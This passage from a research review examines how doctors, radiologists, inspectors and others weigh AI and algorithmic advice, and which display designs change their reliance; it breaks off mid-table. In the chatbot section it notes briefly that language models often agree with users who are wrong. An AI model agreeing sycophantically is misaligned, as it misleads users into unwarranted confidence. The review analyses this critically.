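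Behncke and colleagues suggest paying counsellors a bonus for following the predictions during a pilot. The pilot would show whether the recommended programmes work, which the Swiss trial could not show. A permanent bonus would be risky because it would also pay counsellors to follow advice they had good reason to think was wrong. A bonus based on clients' later employment would let counsellors use what they know, but could also tempt them to concentrate on clients who would soon find work anyway. In Senegal, the law did not allow the researchers to change inspectors' pay.

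Another option is to take the first decision away from staff. Since 1994, American states have ranked new unemployment claimants by their risk of using up their benefits, and have automatically referred those at highest risk to job services until the places run out. A randomized study in Kentucky found that the system shortened time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. That result measures the effect of referral and doesn't show that the ranking picked the people who would gain most.

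Few inspection departments have gone that far. All 29 departments that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed for the draft left the final choice to inspectors, including those that used algorithms. In one of these departments, 14 of the 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations, and only four used them every week.

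## Why people follow or reject AI advice

Job counsellors and inspectors can have several reasons for ignoring a ranking, and field studies seldom separate them. Researchers can separate these reasons in an experiment by keeping the advice the same and changing one thing, such as its supposed source. Judging whether people respond well also requires a benchmark for how much the advice should have influenced them.

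### How far advice should move an estimate

An ideal decision-maker considers how accurate the AI is and how much its estimate adds to what she already knows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, covers both. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

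The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the condition is present, divided by how often it appears when the condition is absent.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of a urinary tract infection, which is odds of 1. An AI tool gives a positive result for 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2, so it raises the odds to 2 and the probability to 67%. A negative result has a ratio of 20/60, or one third, so it lowers the probability to 25%. The negative result should change her estimate more because the tool misses few infections but raises many false alarms. Her new estimate should also depend on her starting one, so if she had begun at 10%, a positive result should raise it only to 18%.

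Suppose the doctor begins at 50% and has already used a dipstick, a strip that detects signs of infection in urine. The dipstick is as accurate as the tool above, so its positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2 and has raised her estimate to 67%. She then gets a positive result from a better AI tool, which gives a positive result for 90% of infected patients and 30% of uninfected ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the dipstick's, she should multiply the two ratios, which gives odds of 6 to 1 and a probability of 86%. But if the AI used the dipstick result as an input, her estimate should be about 75%, because the AI's ratio already includes that evidence and multiplying by the dipstick's ratio would count it twice.

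### The same accuracy from two sources

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish GPs problems of this kind. For each of six invented cases, the GPs estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result and estimated again. The researchers randomly assigned each GP to results from either a dipstick or a hypothetical AI tool, and gave both the same accuracy as the first tool in the example above.

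The GPs changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 10.9 points after an AI result, which is 41% less. Much of the gap came from GPs who largely ignored the AI. About 34% of GPs with the AI changed their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. Assuming these GPs did not change their estimates at all, the rest moved by about 16 points with the AI and 20 with the dipstick. GPs who used the AI tended to work in clinics with more email and video consultations than those who ignored it, but the two groups had similar prescribing habits. The GPs who ignored the AI more often had doubts about the tool and its lack of transparency.

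GPs who did use the AI made other mistakes. They allowed for a negative dipstick result being more informative than a positive one, but treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative. They also prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. In three further cases, every GP saw both results. GPs who learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account revised their estimates almost as much as those who learned that it hadn't.

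Overlapping information probably doesn't explain why the GPs adjusted their judgments less for the AI than for the dipstick. The AI worked partly from medical history, some of which was also in the case description, whereas the dipstick was new evidence. This could justify responding less to the AI, although Huang and colleagues assume that an ideal doctor would respond equally to both. But the GPs made little allowance for the overlap even when the researchers pointed it out, so they are unlikely to have allowed for it unprompted.

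### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied the same problem with a real AI. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and based its predictions only on the image.

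The radiologists worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, and the X-ray with both. Most of them saw each patient only once. But 33 in Vietnam read every patient's X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and another 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could therefore compare a radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without advice.

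Most of the findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

By this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the participants. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgment and the AI's would have reached 0.88. The participants had good reason to take the AI seriously, since the training materials described its performance and included 50 examples of its output. When they saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average error did not fall significantly. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%.

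### Why average accuracy did not rise

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal user of Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which each part can have its own weight:

log(new odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

For an ideal decision-maker, *b* and *d* are both 1. The radiologists' estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so they kept most of the weight on their own view and gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight Bayes' rule would give it. The transplant clinicians' mean weight of advice was also low, at 0.36, although it measures something different.

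Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why radiologists didn't improve. A radiologist who moves her estimate a quarter of the way in the right direction is still more accurate than one who doesn't change it. To become less accurate, she has to move it in the wrong direction or too far. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

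An invented case shows how this can mislead. A finding is present in 15% of patients. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability of the finding at 60%. The AI usually gives about 70% for images with such a shadow, but this time it gives 40%. Although 40% is above the 15% average, it is low for an image with this kind of shadow, so she should lower her estimate. If she ignores the overlap and uses the weights above, she treats the 40% as support for the finding and raises her estimate to 67%.

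The researchers sorted the readings by comparing the AI's estimate alone with what it added to the radiologist's view. In the table, error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Taken alone, the AI's estimate points | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and no further than it should | 25% | −0.095 |
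| In the right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Multiplying each change by its share gives −0.024, +0.017 and +0.009, which sum to almost zero. The AI helped a great deal in a quarter of readings and did a little harm in the rest. It tended to help when it was confident that a finding was absent, and to do harm when its probability was mid-range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure but hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there. Giving the AI more weight without allowing for overlap would therefore enlarge both the harmful and the helpful revisions.

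The experiment directly showed no average improvement, but the explanation depends on the model. If the model instead assumes that the radiologists allow fully for overlap, the estimate of *b* rises from 0.26 to 0.53. That version fits the data much worse, but the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. Their preferred model correctly predicts the directions of the effects in the table but greatly underestimates their size, so the radiologists' behaviour probably had other causes too.

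### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The idea that people resist algorithms became prominent in 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on algorithm aversion. Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants adjusted their estimates more towards numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

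The two results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes, while Logg's had no record of the algorithm's errors. People may expect a machine to be nearly perfect and lose faith in it after a mistake that they would forgive in a person.

Whether people follow an algorithm's advice also depends on the alternative. Logg and her colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with other people's. When participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, their preference for the algorithm weakened. A doctor can therefore trust a risk score more than a stranger's opinion but less than her own. The Danish experiment compared the algorithm's advice with a rapid test that GPs already use during consultations, so it can't show how they would have treated the same advice from a colleague.

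Self-confidence affects how people make that comparison. In one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which people who overestimated their own ability relied too little on AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI assistance. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists would gain.

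The type of task probably matters too, since some research has found people less willing to use algorithms for matters of taste or feeling. But Logg and her colleagues found algorithm appreciation even when people predicted romantic attraction, so this is at most a tendency.

### Errors that form a pattern

People can become suspicious of an AI because its advice looks implausible, even if nobody tells them when it is wrong. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 lay participants decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They used two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose the patients so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

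| | Balanced tool | Tool biased towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the biased tool's systematic errors and stopped following its advice, even when it was right. They compare this with Dietvorst's finding that people become averse to algorithms after seeing them make errors.

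But many participants may have believed what the researchers told them about the diseases. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, yet it was common among the patients in the experiment. Under Bayes' rule, a diagnosis of dengue from a mediocre tool should hardly change the mind of someone who thinks the disease almost never occurs. Participants who reasoned this way would have been right to doubt the advice, but the scoring would have counted them as under-relying whenever the patient had dengue.

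The biased tool still influenced participants. Seeing its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, relative to the effect of the balanced tool's advice. Even their first answers shifted towards dengue as the session went on. The participants may have absorbed the tool's bias while rejecting much of its advice, or they may have learned, correctly, that the experiment contained many dengue patients.

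### Doctors who trusted a false label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which doctors held on to an AI's classification even though their own results contradicted it. In the first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease, and immediately saw whether each patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The drug actually worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovering.

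In the second experiment, 118 other doctors did the same with a useless drug. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness, out of 100 | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
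| Useless drug: rated effectiveness, out of 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Doctors who follow a label may not see the evidence against it. A doctor who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, which is far too few for a useful comparison. But a lack of evidence is only part of the explanation. With the useless drug, the average doctor treated about 11 of the 30 patients in the "low sensitivity" group and left 19 untreated. Treated and untreated patients recovered about equally often, but the doctors still rated the drug as moderately effective.

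Part of the overrating may come from how the doctors understood the question. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may therefore have reported that percentage instead of the improvement over no treatment. This can't explain why they gave the other group lower ratings, because treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

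Being given a ready-made category may influence people's decisions more than their trust in AI does. The experiments with doctors had no comparison group with labels from a human, so they don't show that the doctors trusted the labels because an AI had produced them. In the first of these experiments, neither attitudes towards AI nor the perceived reliability of this AI predicted how often a doctor gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among lay people, using labels that they did not explicitly attribute to AI.

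The Danish GPs, many of whom ignored an AI, knew the disease, estimated the risk before they saw the AI's result, and had long experience with a rival test. Vinas and colleagues, by contrast, presented their doctors with an unknown disease and showed the label before each decision. A doctor with nothing else to go on is right to start from the label, but these doctors mistakenly kept believing it after dozens of patients had shown that it made no difference.

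### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice because it agrees with what they already believe, a tendency called selective adherence. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested for this and for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a school board and deciding which of three new teachers would lose her job. They saw a written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had.

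The score and the written assessment always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed written assessment, while a teacher with a higher score had a bad one. Participants counted as following the score if they dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. In the second and third experiments, that teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others.

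| Share who followed the score | Citizens, first experiment | Citizens, second experiment | Civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher has a Dutch surname | | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher has a Moroccan surname | | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, although the comparison of surnames includes only those of Dutch descent. Participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the consultants in any experiment. In most groups, at least four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Random choices would have matched the score a third of the time, so these groups matched it much less often than chance. This may have been unwise, because the researchers had told participants that the score was 95% accurate,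 and anyone who believed this should probably have given it more weight than a short written comment. The results are good evidence against special deference to algorithms in this task, but they don't show that people used either kind of score well.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret the higher figure for the Moroccan surname in the second experiment as selective adherence. The evidence is thin, because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The design also can't separate selective use of the score from ordinary discrimination. The teacher with the Moroccan surname always had the lowest score, so participants may have been more willing to dismiss her whatever the score was. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to make the problem worse by making prejudice look objective, but they found no sign of this. The share rose from 10.6% to 11.6% with the algorithm,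 compared with 6.2% to 12.9% with the consultants.

Earlier American experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, are better evidence for selective adherence because some participants were not shown a risk score. Lay people predicting whether defendants would reoffend followed a risk score more when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white defendant.

### Civil servants after the benefits scandal

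The third experiment took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to choose which benefit claims officials would check more closely. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, disproportionately families of foreign descent, and ordered them to repay large sums.

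The civil servants in the experiment followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from consultants (p = 0.006). They were also less likely to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan surname, the opposite of what citizens had done a year earlier. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results to greater awareness of discrimination and biased algorithms after the scandal. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the two sources was smaller, at 6.9% against 8.8%, and not statistically significant.

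This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that one algorithm's public failure can reduce reliance on an unrelated one. But the researchers had not surveyed civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may always have differed from other citizens, through training in equal treatment or a stronger wish to appear fair. The figure was also lower for the Moroccan surname when the score came from consultants (7.1%, against 10.7% for the Dutch surname), so distrust of algorithms can't be the only cause.

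### Advice from a chatbot

A doctor's opinion of a patient doesn't change the patient's risk score unless that opinion is in the record. A chatbot's answer, however, depends on what the user tells it, and language models often agree with users who are wrong. A chatbot's agreement is evidence that the user is right only if it agrees with right answers more often than wrong ones. If it agrees with 90% of a user's right answers and 90% of her wrong ones, its agreement should not make her more confident. If it agrees with 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so by Bayes' rule a user who was 70% sure should become 78% sure. A user who treats the chatbot as an independent second opinion will become more confident than that.

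Chatbots also give reasons, which a user can accept or reject separately from the recommendation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and asked them to compare three chatbot advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued friendship over achievement, one adviser recommended the party for the friend's sake. Another also recommended the party, but because going would strengthen the participant's reputation, a reason the participant ranked lower. The third appealed to friendship but recommended staying at home.

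| Adviser | Decision fits the user's values | Reasons fit the user's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, for the friend's sake | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Party, for the user's reputation | Yes | No | 29% |
| Home, for the friendship's sake | No | Yes | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice preferred an adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option, perhaps because they wanted to hear an alternative. The experiment's design makes this less certain, because two advisers recommended the favoured option and split its supporters, while only the third recommended the other option. Together, the first two received 60% of the choices. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do, so some participants may have picked the third adviser because they agreed with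 its recommendation.

There is even weaker evidence that people reject a decision they favour because of the reasons given for it. When two advisers recommended the same option, participants chose the one whose reasons matched their own only slightly more often (31% to 29%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment measured which adviser people would ask, not whether they would follow its advice.

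Results from medicine are also mixed. According to A2 Independent's *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, a 2024 study found that ChatGPT alone diagnosed complex cases better than physicians did, even when the physicians could use it. This resembles the result with the radiologists. But ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which a generative AI tool improved GPs' diagnoses and treatment plans but did not demonstrably improve patients' health in the short term. Unlike a bare probability, such a tool's advice can include a diagnosis or treatment the doctor had not considered, which may make it easier to combine with her own knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI.

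People's willingness to use a chatbot also depends on how much control they would give up. Park and colleagues asked participants which of three advisers, if any, they would use for six new tasks, including answering an apology and screening job candidates. Participants rejected all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

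## Ways of presenting advice that change reliance

Hospitals and agencies can decide what appears on the screen and when, though they can do little about a doctor's self-confidence or an inspector's habits. The default in the Emory simulations made it more work to disagree with the advice. Most designs that researchers have tested since are meant to help people choose which advice to follow.

Users' accuracy alone can't show whether a design helps them tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw an explanation and a separate recommendation for each type of data. The fuller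 display raised appropriate reliance (following right advice or rejecting wrong advice) from 61.8% to 66.9% of cases. Participants who saw it followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They were barely better at telling the two apart, rejecting wrong advice 13 percentage points more often than right advice, compared with 12 points for the simple display. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI.

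### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

If an explanation shows that a high risk score rests on a diagnosis the patient never had, a doctor can discount the score. But reading explanations takes effort, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom study each one. People instead form a general view of how competent the AI is, and that view can improve simply because the AI gives explanations.

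Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, tested AI explanations with 87 optometrists. Each optometrist read 20 cases and decided whether the patient should see a glaucoma specialist within 3 months, in 3 to 12 months, or not for now. An answer was right if it matched whether and when the patient later had surgery. The optometrists judged five cases without AI and five with each of three displays: the AI's recommendation alone, the recommendation with the three features that contributed most to it, and the recommendation with a scorecard of points for each risk factor. The AI was right in four of every five cases.

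| | No AI | Recommendation alone | With top three features | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right referrals | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Wrong advice followed | | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Right advice followed (implied by the other figures) | | about 71% | about 75% | about 78% |
| Median time per case | 35 seconds | 28 seconds | 33 seconds | 33 seconds |

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the recommendation alone. The list of features significantly increased over-reliance, but each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per display, so that result is fragile. Practice may also explain some of the improvement over no AI, because everyone judged the unaided cases first.

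The optometrists followed wrong advice at least as often as right advice with every display. The researchers had picked wrong recommendations that both of their models made, so these patients' records probably pointed to the wrong answer. A list of the most influential features would then repeat the misleading evidence. The optometrists still liked explanations, with 54% preferring the scorecard and only 2% preferring the recommendation alone.

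*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with citations in place of features. The accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Physicians who were initially wrong switched to a right answer 77% of the time when the model's answer came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who were initially right switched to a wrong answer 65% of the time with a citation, compared with 8% without one.

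Following cited answers more often is reasonable if they are right more often. The figures come from sorting the answers by whether they had support, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Even so, the physicians were much worse at telling right advice from wrong when it had a citation. A real source can support a general claim that doesn't apply to the patient.

Showing people a forecast of each choice's outcome can also increase their reliance on AI advice. In a lending pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 lay people decided whether to fund loans. Those who saw the predicted financial return of lending and of not lending tended to follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong.

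### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reply that over-reliance is partly a choice. Following the AI takes no effort, while checking it does. Their argument amounts to saying that people will check when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking

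If studying an explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation doesn't make the AI's recommendation easier to check, so it shouldn't reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments used explanations like this.

In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from an AI. The AI was right about 80% of the time, close to what people managed alone. It explained its answer by highlighting a path to the exit, which went through a wall if the exit was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is quicker than solving a maze of that size.

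Writing out the same path as "left, up, right" and so on was no better than giving no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, although only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. If a person expects the AI to be wrong a fifth of the time and can catch every mistake, checking is worth 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

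Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed this. People working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone in only three of the 24 tasks where the explanations did not allow verification, and in those three they did so without explanations too. They outperformed both in all five tasks where the explanations did allow it.

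This split may be too neat, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and questions about texts, whose answers people can look up or trace. Still, together with the maze experiments, the pattern suggests that how easily people can check the AI's answer is a better guide to whether an explanation will help than how faithfully the explanation describes the AI's reasoning.

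No explanation of a readmission score can let a doctor verify today that a patient will return in three weeks, but she can check the facts behind the score. If the screen shows "no earlier admissions" and the patient mentions a stay last month, she knows the score is too low. Displaying the facts would not reveal that a model had given correct facts the wrong weight.

### Asking for a judgment first

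Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept the advice. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose, and Buçinca and colleagues call such devices cognitive forcing functions. They tested three on 199 crowd workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The first design asked for an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, the second made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The study compared these designs with working without AI and with seeing the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The AI was correct for 75% of the meals.

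When the suggestion appeared immediately, people followed wrong advice about the ingredient 64% of the time. With the prompts to think, that share fell to 48%. The share who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% who found it without any AI.

Overall accuracy in picking the ingredient barely changed, at 57% with the prompts and 56% without them. These averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The prompts therefore reduced reliance on wrong advice by more than they reduced reliance on right advice, which is some improvement in judgment. But right advice was three times as common, so the losses on it nearly cancelled the gains. A hospital might still use such prompts if following bad advice does much more harm than missing good advice.

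The three prompts (a first judgment, a delay and a button) did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Participants rated the prompted versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more mentally demanding. People tended to resist wrong advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less. When participants had to choose both the ingredient to replace and its replacement, the prompts clearly helped against wrong advice only among people who enjoy hard thinking. People who enjoy hard thinking and those who don't improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient.

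Delays are a more serious problem in a clinic, where a 30-second wait takes up an eighth of a four-minute consultation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which lay people worked under time pressure. They answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice before making a decision than when they saw it afterwards.

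### Information without a recommendation

A tool can also organise the facts of a case and leave the conclusion to the person. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 doctors and other clinicians trained to treat serious injuries. In an online simulation, participants listened to reports on 12 injured children and had limited time to decide whether each needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI support for three of the children. For three others, a simulated AI display collected the findings as the report went on and marked abnormal or worsening values. For the remaining six, the same display ended with risk predictions and recommendations, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

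Compared with no support, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with the information alone (95% interval 0.79 to 1.98) and 1.80 times as high with recommendations added (1.21 to 2.70). Neither display slowed people down. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so these results don't establish that adding recommendations works better than information alone.

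Another reason for doubt is that most final answers came before the recommendation, which appeared only when the spoken report ended. Until then the two displays worked the same way, yet early answers were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was due to follow and 55% when none was. Participants may have waited for the recommendation on hard cases, leaving the easier ones for early answers. The mix of cases may also have differed. The recommendations changed few answers once they appeared. Participants then switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of the 306 decisions with a right recommendation, and to the wrong answer in 2 of the 102 with a wrong one.

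The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a summary of the facts is enough. Such a summary may have other advantages. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research on nutrition choices in which people learned from explanations shown without a recommendation, but learned nothing when a recommendation followed their own decision.

### Choosing which facts to show

A medical record holds far more than a doctor can read in a few minutes, so the designer of a display has to decide what to include. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that has access to the whole record and selects a few facts for each case. The decision-maker gets these facts instead of a prediction, and she can check them and combine them with what she knows.

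The effect of showing only some facts depends on how the reader interprets the missing ones. Suppose a blood test is abnormal in 20% of patients, and the tool always shows the result when it is abnormal. When the result isn't shown, a reader whom Guo and Spiess would call naive ignores the reason for its absence and assumes a 20% chance that it is abnormal. A sophisticated reader knows how the tool chooses what to show and concludes that the result is normal.

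Guo and Spiess show that a selection of facts designed for sophisticated readers can work very badly for naive ones, and that finding the best such selection can be too hard for a computer. They recommend designing for naive readers, for whom simple methods work well. In a calculation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, their method chose up to ten facts for each home, which cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home.

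The ten chosen facts even did better than all 43 characteristics other than price, which is possible because the algorithm can leave out facts that would mislead the reader about this particular home. The algorithm apparently also has access to the price when it chooses. A hospital tool would probably lose some of this advantage, because it would have to choose facts before anyone knew whether the patient would return. The calculation involved no people, and real readers may be less consistent than the naive reader and less well informed about how common each fact is.

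### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

A hospital could try to keep bad advice from people instead of helping them recognise it. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) test auditor models trained on a predictive model's past predictions to recognise patients for whom it was likely to be wrong or very uncertain. If the auditor flags a patient, the clinician sees no prediction.

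The test used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University's hospital in Tennessee and a hospital in Boston. One task was to predict death or a transfer to intensive care, and the other was to predict a return within 30 days of discharge. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, with a range where the three auditors differed.

| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Weak predictions hidden |
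|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care, Vanderbilt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Death or intensive care, Boston | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Return within 30 days, Vanderbilt | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Return within 30 days, Boston | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89–0.92 |

Hiding predictions helped when clinicians were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. In most rows, it mainly moved the results back towards what clinicians achieved alone, as expected from lower reliance alone. The exception was returns at Vanderbilt, where the best auditor reached 0.914 and clinicians alone reached 0.905.

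The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but their responses to the AI were simulated. The simulation changed a decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had. In those cases, it always changed the decision for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and changed it 20% of the time for everyone else. These rules can't show how real clinicians would react when they see no prediction. They might assume the patient is at low risk, or place more trust in the predictions they do see.

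The return figures are also strange. About half the patients counted as returning, and clinicians' AUC was above 0.9, far higher than on ordinary wards. The outcome may partly reflect the clinicians' own decisions to admit patients, so the results may not apply to ordinary readmission scores.

Hiding weak advice helps only if the person does better without it, and cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for doctors too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment only 47% of the time in complex cases, where the AI's advice was also relatively poor. An auditor would therefore need to predict both the doctor's mistakes and the AI's.

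### Recommendations for the decisions people get wrong

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, build the decision-maker's likely response into the algorithm. A recommendation matters only when it changes a decision, so they argue that designers should choose recommendations that give the best results in those cases, even if they aren't the best guesses across all cases.

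Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 55 of them will return to hospital. An ordinary tool would recommend a nurse visit for all of them. But the doctor can see that 40 are frail, and will book visits for those 40 whatever the tool recommends. Of the other 60, only 15 will return. If she follows the tool for these 60, she books 45 unnecessary visits and makes the right decision for 55 of the 100 patients. If the tool instead recommends no visits, she overrides it for the frail patients, follows it for the rest, and makes the right decision for 85.

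McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea on 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 applicants. They knew each applicant's role, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineers were good hires, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Either role or personality type alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

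For each type of applicant, the predictive algorithm recommended the best choice across all applicants of that type. The complementary algorithm left out engineers, since participants needed no help with them, and recommended the best choice across the rest. Their recommendations differed only for type E, where most of the good applicants were presumably engineers. Two more versions gave no recommendation for types B and C, where the advice was less useful.

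| Algorithm | Right decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
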